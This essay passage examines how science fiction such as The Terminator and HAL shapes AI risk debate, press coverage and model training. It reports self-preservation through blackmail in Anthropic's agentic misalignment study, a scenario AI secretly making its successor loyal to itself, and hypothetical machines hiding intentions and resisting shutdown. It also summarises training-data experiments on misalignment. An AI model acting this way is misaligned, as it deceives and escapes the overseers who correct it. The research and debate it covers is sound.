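*AI 2027* is a harder case because it was meant as a forecast. The 2025 scenario describes in detail how AI might develop over the following years. In one passage, an AI called Agent-4 is assigned to design its successor, Agent-5, and secretly works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Unlike a screenplay, the scenario was published with numerical estimates. Writing events out in order can also expose gaps that a general warning hides, since the writer has to say who notices what and when.

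The arithmetic still applies to these scenarios. The full sequence of events in each is much less likely than the general danger, though each vivid detail may make it feel more likely. Showing that one month of a scenario is wrong also does little to weaken the case for the general danger. Readers do best to pick out the steps that would matter in many other scenarios, such as giving an AI the job of designing its successor, and judge those separately.

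### Fiction in the training data

In 2007 Yudkowsky could assume that a story about AI had no effect on AI. That assumption is no longer safe, because language models learn from human writing, including stories about robots. Companies then train a model further to act as a helpful assistant, but the model may keep some of what it learned about how AIs behave in stories.

The blog post *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories?* sets out this idea with HAL, Skynet and *The Matrix* as examples. Its author pointed out that the misbehaviour would be real even if the pattern came from fiction. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called the wider problem self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned when it acts on aims its developers did not intend. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, he urged companies to avoid "creating evil AI because some folks worried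 that AI would be evil". A commenter who agreed wanted a clear statement that people had not been wrong to write the texts.

*Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, made the question pressing. AI models working in an invented company learned that they were about to be replaced, and some blackmailed an employee to prevent it. Anthropic had seen nothing like this in real use at the time. Its own model misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which counts against the view that it was only playing along with a story.

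Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause for the company in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model, Claude, to act on its own with software tools. They think Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs earlier, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

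To test the idea, the researchers trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves according to Claude's constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, they added about 12,000 stories in which characters also handled stress and criticism well, and misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on stories together with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

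This is good evidence that fiction can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The researchers did not test whether a model trained without science fiction would blackmail anyone. Using 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas also nearly eliminated misbehaviour in related tests. The company gave a simpler account in public. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), it attributed the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

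### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They trained several small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. For one model they removed nearly all of it, including science fiction, news and safety research. For others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations.

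They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. Some questions matched situations in the added documents, while others came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Matching questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% |
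| Bad-AI documents added only at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% means little by itself, especially since it did not appear on the textbook questions. The 74% is more worrying, and so is the drop when the researchers removed text about AI. But the model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, so such text can't be the whole explanation.

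The effects became harder to interpret after the researchers trained the models to be assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about good AIs. The model whose training included text about bad AIs throughout chose it 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to plenty of it. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

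Their results are also weaker evidence about films than the headlines about science fiction suggest. The text they removed mixed fiction with journalism and research, so nobody can tell which part mattered. When they tried pure fiction, including versions of classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion added, it worked much less well than documents that described an AI's choices directly. This is in some tension with the results for Claude. Anthropic's stories may have helped more because they narrated a character's reasons for acting well, while the novels were mostly plot and scenery.

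OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a larger model and found a much smaller effect. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, they trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. The copies still differed in the expected order on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. But the good-AI and bad-AI copies behaved about equally well in chat on average, and the three did not differ significantly in tests where the model acted on its own. The bad-AI copy even did better on some tests. OpenAI cautioned that there may have been too few documents.

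### Which characters models imitate

A model may also learn from stories that contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, a helpful adviser is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

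In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a different model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. It picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. In early experiments, making the characters AIs instead of humans did not significantly increase the effect. If ordinary training works the same way, HAL, who is courteous and competent until the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, could be a worse influence than Skynet, which hardly has a personality, and a polite human traitor could be as bad as HAL. *Story Imprinting* also mentions an earlier study that traced an AI's statement that it did not want to be shut down to its training text. One of the most influential documents was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

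Removing robot films from the training data would therefore leave many possible sources of the same behaviour. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* discusses filtering out all text that predicts AI will turn against people, which would also remove safety research and news. An alternative is to keep the stories but label them as good or bad. The labels might need to be quite explicit, because models don't seem to discount doubtful sources much. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), replacing invented people and institutions in training documents with respected ones had little effect on how well a model learned the documents' false claims. The paper did not test documents clearly labelled as fiction.

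### A cause, but still not a record

Finn wrote in an October 2026 column, *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. The experiments support the weaker claim that stories and other documents about AI can change a model's behaviour, sometimes a lot, but that the effect depends on when the model reads them, what they contain and what training follows. In the OpenAI experiments, the effect had mostly disappeared by the end.

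Even a strong effect would not make *The Terminator* evidence in the sense Yudkowsky was attacking. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause people to withdraw their money until it does fail. An economist would have good reason to study the rumour and its spread, but would not use it to estimate how much money the bank had before the withdrawals. Similarly, researchers can learn from HAL's popularity what a model may have absorbed, but they can't treat the film as a record of how a computer behaved, because its events are invented.

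An author's opinion can count as evidence, as Vinge's did slightly, and its weight depends on how much the author knew. A story's effect on a model through training hardly depends on the author's knowledge, and a silly plot that thousands of people have retold online may have more influence than a careful forecast that few have read. Researchers can measure this effect by training models with and without the story and comparing them, though the results could differ for the next model.

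## Terminator pictures in the press and the fear of sounding absurd

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is about films that people recall in conversation. In the 2010s, journalists often brought up the film themselves by putting a picture of the Terminator beside news about AI risk. People who worked on the subject came to dread these pictures because they thought readers would laugh at the picture and skip the argument.

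### The "Terminator centre"

In November 2012, the University of Cambridge publicized a plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wanted it to study threats to human survival, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change, nuclear war and AI. According to the Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), Price thought computers could become a threat if they started to direct resources towards their own goals. He compared this to how people endanger other animals by using up the resources those animals need.

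Many of the headlines were about robots. One said a "Terminator centre" would open at Cambridge. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre planned, "believe it or not", to study robots taking over the world "Terminator style". SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) asked whether mankind needed to fear an artificially intelligent nemesis, and only then listed biotechnology and climate change. The Register, a British technology site, wrote that "boffins" (British slang for scientists) were worried about machines like the Terminator or HAL.

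In a LessWrong thread from that week, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a reader went through 16 of the news stories. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's story had no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or Schwarzenegger. The sample is small and covers a single announcement, so we can't infer from it how often the press as a whole did this. The scientists had little control over such references. Rees wrote the body of the Guardian's story himself, without any science fiction, but the Terminator still appeared in the heading.

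Some people in the thread did not mind the headlines. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied such risks, said the Cambridge group had deliberately sought a "media splash". The author of the thread guessed that the number of people who had heard the term "existential risk" had doubled a few times that day. Another reader said that conversations on the subject usually started with the Terminator and moved through drones and Skynet to general AI, with listeners stopping wherever they felt comfortable. That comment, from the same week as the headlines that others found damaging, is anecdotal evidence for the familiarity claim.

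*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, written by Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, explains why the same Terminator picture kept appearing in the press. Editors want contrast, and a venerable university studying a wild future threat makes a good story. They illustrate it with an image everyone recognizes, even when the researchers have clearly explained that the real danger is very different. Other outlets then copy the story and distort it a little more. Journalists, like everyone else, get their idea of the subject from this coverage, and they use the same image next time.

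The habit continued in November 2019, when The Next Web (2019) described the T-800, the android Schwarzenegger plays, as the symbol of people's existential fears about AI. It took the film more seriously than it had taken the Cambridge centre seven years earlier, and presented the plot as a story about a machine whose makers gave it the wrong objective.

### From a resemblance to a dismissal

The trivialization charge is that films lead readers to dismiss warnings about AI without considering the reasons for them. A reader notices that a warning resembles a film, remembers that the film is silly, and concludes that the warning is silly too.

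The last step relies on the absurdity heuristic, which Yudkowsky described in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), a post that doesn't mention films. People who use it judge how likely a claim is by how far it departs from what normally happens. Eggs don't unscramble themselves and the dead don't come back to life, so a story in which they do seems improbable. For most of history, a thinking machine would have seemed improbable for the same reason.

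Yudkowsky suspected that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when it is part of a plan. Someone who says they saw a little blue man in the street merely seems odd. People react much more sharply to someone who plans to jump off a cliff, believing the blue man will catch them, or who asks for their wallet in exchange for the blue man's gold. Warnings about AI may provoke this sharper reaction because they usually come with a request, such as for research money or limits on what companies may build.

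Sandberg connected the heuristic to films and broadened it. He thought people dismiss a claim as silly because it sounds improbable, but may also do so because it makes no difference to their lives, comes from people with low status, or could cause trouble among their friends and colleagues. He compared the reaction to disgust because it spreads by contact, so a message that resembles a silly one seems silly whatever its merits. A picture of a robot with red eyes can therefore make the researchers seem silly by association.

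Some writers did ridicule concern about AI risk. In The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studies superheroes addressed a mock letter to the Cambridge centre. The professor wrote that it was rare to find people willing to look sillier than a superhero scholar, and marvelled that scientists were the ones taking "James Cameron's robot holocaust seriously". The Week's column *Artificial intelligence is silly* summed up the worry as evil computers "like the ones in Terminator" that would one day try to kill everybody, and called Elon Musk's theories about it either moronic or too heady to follow.

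### When "absurd" is a good reason

Sandberg imagined that experts disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth. Most people would gladly pay astronomers to find out, even if the risk was probably low. Almost everyone would rightly refuse to pay for a study of the danger from people summoning demons. But many people put AI in the same category as demons before checking whether experts disagree about it.

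Yudkowsky described three situations in which the heuristic fails. First, people may know the laws that govern what they are looking at, and then they should trust those laws over the heuristic. Most objects fall, but someone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise has no reason to call it absurd. Second, people may ignore abstract evidence, such as the results of studies, because the conclusion sounds wrong. Third, the patterns they rely on may not last, and he thought they usually don't over fifty years of technological change. He still saw limits on what could happen, since as far as he knew, none of the twentieth century's surprises had broken the law of conservation of energy.

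He also made the stronger claim that crying "Absurd!" at predictions had worked worse over the last few centuries than saying "I don't know". Commenters disagreed, and one objected that famous examples of wrongly mocked predictions are a selected sample, since nobody remembers the mocked predictions that failed. The same commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out about right.

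Another commenter suggested supposing that people give each "absurd" prediction a 1% chance, but that one in ten comes true. The arithmetic shows that a great deal depends on how strongly they mean the word. One way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. For ten predictions of which one comes true, the scores are:

| Chance given to each prediction | Score |
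|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 26 |
| 1% | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Someone who gives a strange claim a 1% chance does worse than a forecaster who knows the true rate, but still about nine times better than someone who says "I don't know". At 0.1% that advantage disappears, and at one in a million a single miss ruins their score. So it is sensible to count strangeness as some evidence against a claim, but a mistake to treat it as nearly conclusive. The rate of one in ten is made up, and nobody knows the true rate for warnings about new technology.

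The heuristic is likely to fail on claims like the warning about AI. Instrumental convergence is an abstract argument, and a reader who judges the warning by the Terminator picture never considers that argument. People's experience of earlier computers is also a poor guide to machines that may be much more capable. But nobody can calculate what an advanced AI will do as a physicist can calculate a balloon's path, so a reader who examines the argument may still reasonably reject it. Sounding absurd is not evidence for the warning either. A commenter made this point to Yudkowsky by citing Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers but also at Bozo the Clown.

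Sandberg considered several ways for researchers to avoid ridicule. They could use a dull title such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then neither the public nor grantmakers would care. They could speak only to important people, but he thought such people were often more afraid of looking foolish than others were. He preferred to lead an audience slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, though he admitted that this might take a lifetime. Many safety writers took a much quicker approach and said that the danger was nothing like the Terminator.

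### "Nothing like the Terminator"

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, began *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014) by declaring that the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator". He granted that the android was strong, armoured and persistent, but said it lacked the one feature that should worry people, extreme intelligence. Humans have somewhat larger brains than chimpanzees, and as a result the survival of many other species depends on what humans decide. Software that reached human-level intelligence could copy itself, train each copy in a different skill and run the copies together as a committee of geniuses.

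Armstrong gave the example of a spam filter that, if it became powerful enough, might reduce spam by killing the spammers or shutting down the internet, because nobody had thought to tell it not to. He expected such a system to hide these tendencies while it was weak, since it could not do its job if people turned it off. He therefore objected that the film gets the danger wrong, but didn't claim that it put readers off.

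Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host, discussed the films with Yudkowsky in 2018, in an exchange that the pseudonymous writer skluug later reproduced. Harris called the Terminator scenario a "cartoon fear" and a straw man that opponents kept attributing to people like him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who insisted on putting a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible thought that computer chips would break the laws of physics and spontaneously develop a desire to hurt people.

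In the transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (MIRI, 2018), Yudkowsky defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. If a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people made, they would become very good at making paperclips, and they would still remember to grow food and defend themselves. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that pursued paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well, and it would be dangerous even if it hated no one.

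Harris also raised an objection from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had said he would simply unplug such a machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky asked what Tyson would do if he were locked in a box, watched by an armed guard less intelligent than he was. Tyson would be unlikely to start by shouting demands. An audience that expects a machine to announce itself with gunfire, as the Terminator does, may not consider that a machine might also hide its intentions.

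In 2019, Vox ran an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews under a headline saying that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator and would be "creepier". Matthews drew on two scenarios from *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano rejected the usual image of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first, machine learning makes society better and better at getting whatever it can measure, and this slowly leads to catastrophe. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, until there is a sudden breakdown.

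Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. According to skluug, Christiano replied that he had meant it to include control of the military. The second scenario was therefore closer to the films than the headline suggested.

Piper raised a different objection in March 2021 as a guest on the podcast The Weeds. Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that was "for real". She replied that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that work on the subject had been "sort of damaged" by stories in which robots develop a deep loathing of humanity and come with guns. She said people who have those stories in mind will naturally find the whole idea ridiculous.

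Of these writers, only Piper said plainly that films had harmed the cause. Armstrong, Yudkowsky and Matthews mainly said that films describe the danger wrongly, and Harris complained about an argument that opponents used. Anyone can check a complaint about accuracy by comparing the film with the warning. In 2022 skluug did this and concluded that the critics had misdescribed the film. That would not answer Piper's complaint, because even an accurate film can make a subject seem ridiculous.

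### Sceptics who blame films for the fear

Safety writers complained that films made people laugh at AI risk, but sceptics thought the films led people to believe in it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known scientific case for the sceptics in their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in the evolution of violent primates. Female Asian elephants, they noted, are intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They also argued that AI had no need to develop a survival instinct because it did not go through natural selection. Zador and LeCun thought that worrying about the Terminator distracted people from likelier harms.

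Zador and LeCun agree with Yudkowsky on more than their title suggests. They hold that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. They infer that AI will serve whatever goals people set for it, while he infers that it could pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill. They disagree mainly about what the machine does when someone tries to interrupt it. Zador and LeCun argue that AI lacks a survival instinct, but the coffee robot resists being switched off without having one. They also cite Asimov's First Law in support of their view, although the law often fails to prevent trouble in his own stories.

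That same year, BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* reported that researchers feared the latest film in the series would mislead the public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said the films did not match how people build AI systems. Grefenstette also made his flat dismissal of the danger to the BBC. Futurism reported that Bengio also thought superintelligent AI was very far off and perhaps impossible, while Joanna Bryson, an AI expert at the University of Bath, saw some good in getting people to think about autonomous weapons.

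Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger. National Geographic describes him as the founder of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, and VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* lists him among those who think AI could end humanity. He could still object to the films without contradicting himself, because a film can be wrong about how AI works even if AI is dangerous.

Other sceptics worried about the effect on laws. ITIF (2016), a technology policy think tank in Washington, urged policymakers not to rely on science fiction films to understand technology. It cited a 2015 study in which 22% of American adults said they were afraid of AI, more than said they were afraid of death. The figure doesn't show where the fear came from. ITIF itself traced paranoia about evil machines in popular culture back more than 200 years, long before films existed, so Hollywood may have adopted an existing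 fear.

Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argued that dystopian stories prepare the public to accept heavy regulation based on hypothetical worst cases. It quoted the business professor John Jordan, who observed that writers had explored no other technology as fully as robots before it went on sale. Legal scholars have used the same reasoning against proposals to pause AI development or license developers. Citing social science research, they argue that decades of murderous machines on screen encourage audiences to see AI negatively, and that lawmakers should allow for this distortion before they act. They add that a pause might be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer the status quo.

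These are reasons to examine public fear carefully, but they don't show that it is mistaken. A voter who first worried about AI because of a film may since have found better reasons. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) is more cautious than most versions of the charge. It says only that the films' picture of AI doesn't match reality and "may even harm its popular perception". It was responding to Schwarzenegger's 2023 remark that the films' director, James Cameron, had predicted the future.

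Jerry Kaplan, who taught at Stanford University, put more of the blame on the field's name. In *AI's PR Problem*, Kaplan (2017) suggested that people would worry less if researchers had called it something like "anthropic computing". He also thought that press reports about killer robots went unchallenged because the field lacked a coherent theory that outsiders could use to judge its progress. If he was right, replacing the pictures would not have calmed people much.

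### Refuting the film instead of the argument

The computer scientist Amnon Eden noticed a third effect, on the quality of the debate. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) wrote for policymakers about the technological singularity, a predicted turning point at which intelligence far beyond the human level appears. He complained of a trend for illustrating articles with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, which he thought presented a dumbed-down and often mocked version of the idea. Critics then attacked film plots instead of researchers' hypotheses, and some even attributed those plots to authors who had taken care to reject them.

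According to Eden, nearly all the serious literature dismisses the robot uprising and attributes the danger to indifference. People farm pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. A much more intelligent machine might treat people the same way. An essay that explains why computers won't come to hate anyone therefore doesn't answer this argument.

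Eden cited only two articles as examples of misattributed plots, one from the Guardian and one from Ars Technica, so he didn't establish how common the mistake was. Zador and LeCun used HAL and Skynet to introduce the view they opposed, but they gave a general argument about evolution that would apply even if neither film existed.

Researchers had also helped cause the confusion. Eden noted that philosophers and scientists, including Stephen Hawking, had used films to illustrate their points. He didn't object to every story, and he thought *2001* and *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a manipulative android, were subtler than *The Terminator*. If writers needed a fantasy at all, he recommended *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless pupil sets magical forces to work and cannot control them.

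### Opposite predictions

The trivialization and exaggeration charges predict opposite effects on readers, so an average could hide both. If a Terminator picture lowered concern by 10 points on a 100-point scale for half of readers and raised it by 10 points for the rest, the average would not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the picture had no effect.

Both charges could be true of the same person. Fear of looking foolish matters most in front of colleagues, such as on a grant committee, and hardly at all in an anonymous survey. Someone might tell a pollster that AI frightens them, yet vote against funding research on it because they would be embarrassed to support it in front of the committee. A survey like the one ITIF cited would not detect that embarrassment.

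Other people respond to the comparison with curiosity. BBC News' *AI threats: Can The Matrix and other sci-fi films teach us anything?* describes a British television presenter who interviewed a researcher about the risk of extinction in 2023. The presenter said that, having no experience of the subject, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the warning they were discussing, had used the Pixar film *WALL-E* to explain how people might become completely dependent on machines.

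Nearly all the evidence for the trivialization charge from these years is testimony. Piper, Sandberg and Eden described what they thought had happened to their subject, and since all three wanted people to take it seriously, they were more likely to notice ridicule than quiet agreement. The column in The Week and the mock letter to Cambridge are examples of ridicule, but their writers might have found something else to mock. The LessWrong reader's count of 16 stories is a measurement, but of what editors printed rather than how readers reacted.

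## The 2022 defence of the Terminator comparison

For years, safety writers had mostly answered the Terminator comparison by denying it. In March 2022, a pseudonymous blogger, skluug, objected to that response in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), which skluug published on the blog Infinite Clout and reposted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. The post was a reply to Piper's appearance on The Weeds, and in it skluug claimed "zero relevant expertise". If asked whether the threat in the film was real, skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel.

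### Two premises

The post's main argument is that rogue AI makes a plausible story for the same two reasons it is a real concern. People may eventually build AI that is more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. skluug thought these two statements adequately summarized the case for taking the risk seriously, especially in a field whose members disagree about the details. A listener who asks about the Terminator has already grasped both. Correcting that person makes them feel stupid and wastes the public interest that a famous film creates. The philosopher Toby Ord thought this kind of interest had helped in the case of asteroids.

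The two premises are easy to accept because they are only about what may happen. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity can agree with both, as can someone who thinks the chance is 90%. The premises are a good reason to ask how large the risk is, but they don't help answer that question.

### What Skynet wants

Piper and Harris had both complained about films in which machines come to hate people. skluug replied by quoting dialogue from the first two *Terminator* films. Skynet sees people as a threat in the first and resists being switched off in the second. Neither speech mentions hatred, and Schwarzenegger plays the killer android without emotion. skluug suggests that critics were confusing *Terminator* with *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague.

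Yglesias noticed in Slow Boring the following month that the two films explain Skynet's motive differently. He took the first to mean that Skynet had an instruction to eliminate threats and decided that this included everybody. In the second, people really are a threat to Skynet, which can't achieve its goals if it is dead. The dialogue closely supports his reading of the second film, but his reading of the first requires some guessing, because the soldier who describes the war never says what instructions Skynet had.

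This part of the defence holds up well, and some sceptics of AI risk read such films the same way. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun described HAL's attack on the crew as self-preservation, but still thought such scenarios reflected a misunderstanding of AI. Several people who had denied the likeness turned out not to remember the film or not to have seen it. In an article for Vox, Matthews had described Skynet as something people built on purpose to slaughter other people. In a comment under the post, someone who appears to be Matthews admits not having seen the film for a while before writing the article. Another reader had often repeated the complaint that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, then watched *Terminator 2* for the first time and was embarrassed.

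### Where the likeness fails

skluug conceded that most of *The Terminator* is about an assassin from the future, which is absurd and a large part of why serious people scorn the film. But people who ask whether AI risk is like the film aren't asking about time travel. They want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity.

The post also accepts that the film makes the war too evenly matched, since Skynet never does anything especially clever. But it says the accurate reply would then be that the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

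Another concession was that many researchers expected AI to fail in other ways. Skynet is a single system that becomes dangerous very quickly, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described. Christiano's scenario of a slow slide into catastrophe has no equivalent of Skynet, though he said that his other scenario, the sudden breakdown, "really is more like Terminator". The comparison therefore fit some, but not all, of what researchers feared in 2022. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That could happen in either scenario.

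The post said almost nothing about the killer robots, an omission its author later called its most glaring hole. Several commenters thought the androids were the main problem with the comparison, because they suggest that the danger lies in machines with bodies and guns. One complained that for every ten minutes the films spend on their message, they spend three hours undermining it. The author answered that no particular route to an AI takeover was likely, and that an army of androids was at least easy to picture. Nobody would be comfortable having to fight one, so the picture would hardly make the danger seem trivial. This is a fair answer to the charge of trivialization, but it doesn't help a viewer who concludes that AI is safe as long as it has no body.

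### Saying no, then describing Skynet

skluug guessed that safety writers denied the fairly close likeness between AI risk and *The Terminator* because they reasoned from the effect they wanted. People think the film is silly, and advocates don't want AI risk to seem silly, so they say it isn't like the film. skluug called this "fundamentally dishonest", but accused advocates of motivated reasoning rather than deliberate deception, and argued that a speaker in a good-faith discussion should care first about whether a message is true.

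The post also predicts that denying the resemblance will fail. People find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and advocates can't leave that part out. Someone who hears that AI risk is nothing like the Terminator, then hears about a machine that kills everyone, may wonder whether they misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. Armstrong's 2014 example of a deceitful spam filter had followed this pattern. The post recommends admitting with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, but sticking to it.

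The charge of dishonesty was too strong. "Is it like the Terminator?" can mean "Will androids hunt us?" or "Might machines wipe us out?", and someone who worries about AI can honestly answer no to the first and yes to the second. A bare "no" can still mislead a listener who meant the second. In a follow-up, the author withdrew the charge as too idealistic, because likeness is subjective and many conversations about AI are too short to explain fully. The prediction that a denial will backfire is plausible, but the post supports it only by imagining how a listener would react.

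### Yglesias and the offstage war

Yglesias had loved the films since childhood and had seen each of them dozens of times, but he knew that most people remembered them as being about an android who gets into fights. If he told such a person that *The Terminator* was about catastrophic AI risk, they would "understandably think I'm an idiot". He therefore recommended the comparison only if the speaker makes clear that the worry is Skynet's decision to start a nuclear war, which happens offstage, and not the androids.

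The researcher in Yglesias's sample conversation does this, answering "Basically!" but immediately ruling out androids with shotguns, and ends by recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yglesias admitted that he had only skimmed the book himself, which gave some support to his point that most people would never read it. A careful denial contains much the same information. "Basically, except for the androids" and "Not really, but it might fight being switched off" differ mostly in whether the agreement or the disagreement comes first. Yglesias thought that agreeing first would keep the listener interested, while Piper feared that it would make them laugh.

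He also thought the series was right about why the problem would be hard to solve. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but in *Terminator 3* it turns out that she only delayed the war. Yglesias compared this with the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China, whose armed forces all fear falling behind. Sabotage can damage one project, but the rivals carry on, and an American ban on AI research would just let China take the lead. Other science fiction avoids this difficulty. Asimov's robots have the Three Laws, and in William Gibson's novels a police force stops anyone from building a general AI. Yglesias concluded that somebody would have to work out how to make a superintelligent machine safe.

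His account of military rivalry is a serious argument, but the plot of *Terminator 3* adds nothing to it. Skynet had to survive the second film for there to be a third, whether or not sabotage would work in real life. People who accept that states compete can also reach a different conclusion. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want a worldwide ban that would also bind China, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Films are not evidence about whether such a ban is achievable.

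Yglesias made a weaker argument when he wrote that complacent researchers' annoyance with the films was "good evidence" that worried researchers should embrace them. The annoyance shows that some sceptics believe the films frighten people, but Piper and other safety writers were just as annoyed because they believed the films made people laugh. Neither group's annoyance shows what audiences think.

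Yglesias also said more than once that he didn't know how important public awareness was. He had started thinking about it after a student complained that hardly anyone at his top university was paying attention to AI safety, a complaint Yglesias sympathized with. His case for the comparison applies only if the specialists working on AI safety need the public's support. If a few hundred of them can make AI safe without it, it makes little difference whether the public understands them.

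### Engineers, officials and everyone else

A commenter on the 2022 post argued that the people who mattered most were the most likely to react badly to the comparison. Machine-learning engineers and people in technology policy were often already sceptical, and their jobs rewarded a practical outlook. They were also busy, so they decided quickly whether an idea deserved attention, and if it looked silly they never heard the argument. The commenter thought it was fair to emphasize the differences from the film when talking to them, because those differences were real.

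The same commenter worried that listeners would think the speaker's concern came from a film. This is a different problem from ridicule, because a listener may find *The Terminator* frightening and serious and still be right to ignore someone who learned about AI from it. The speaker can deal with this by immediately giving the reason for the concern, as Yglesias's researcher tries to do, though that is harder in a headline or a short meeting.

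In the follow-up, the author replied that the right audience depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. The companies building AI might manage it without help, or it might take work by nonprofits and universities, or even public spending on the scale of green-energy subsidies or the Apollo programme. The author thought the field was relying on nonprofits and universities in 2022, and so needed to persuade experts. A larger effort would need support from voters, who had come to care about climate change even though the author considered it a more abstract problem. But public concern about the climate had followed agreement among scientists, so advocates might still have to persuade experts first.

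The two audiences also overlap. The author suspected that many experts avoided the field because it would seem strange to their friends and families. Nobody can explain instrumental convergence to everyone at a party, so even a specialist needs a short version, which sounds like science fiction. On the podcast, Piper had suggested Philip Morris, the cigarette company, as a better comparison. The author couldn't tell what an AI like Philip Morris would do, or whether anyone would think it was a big deal.

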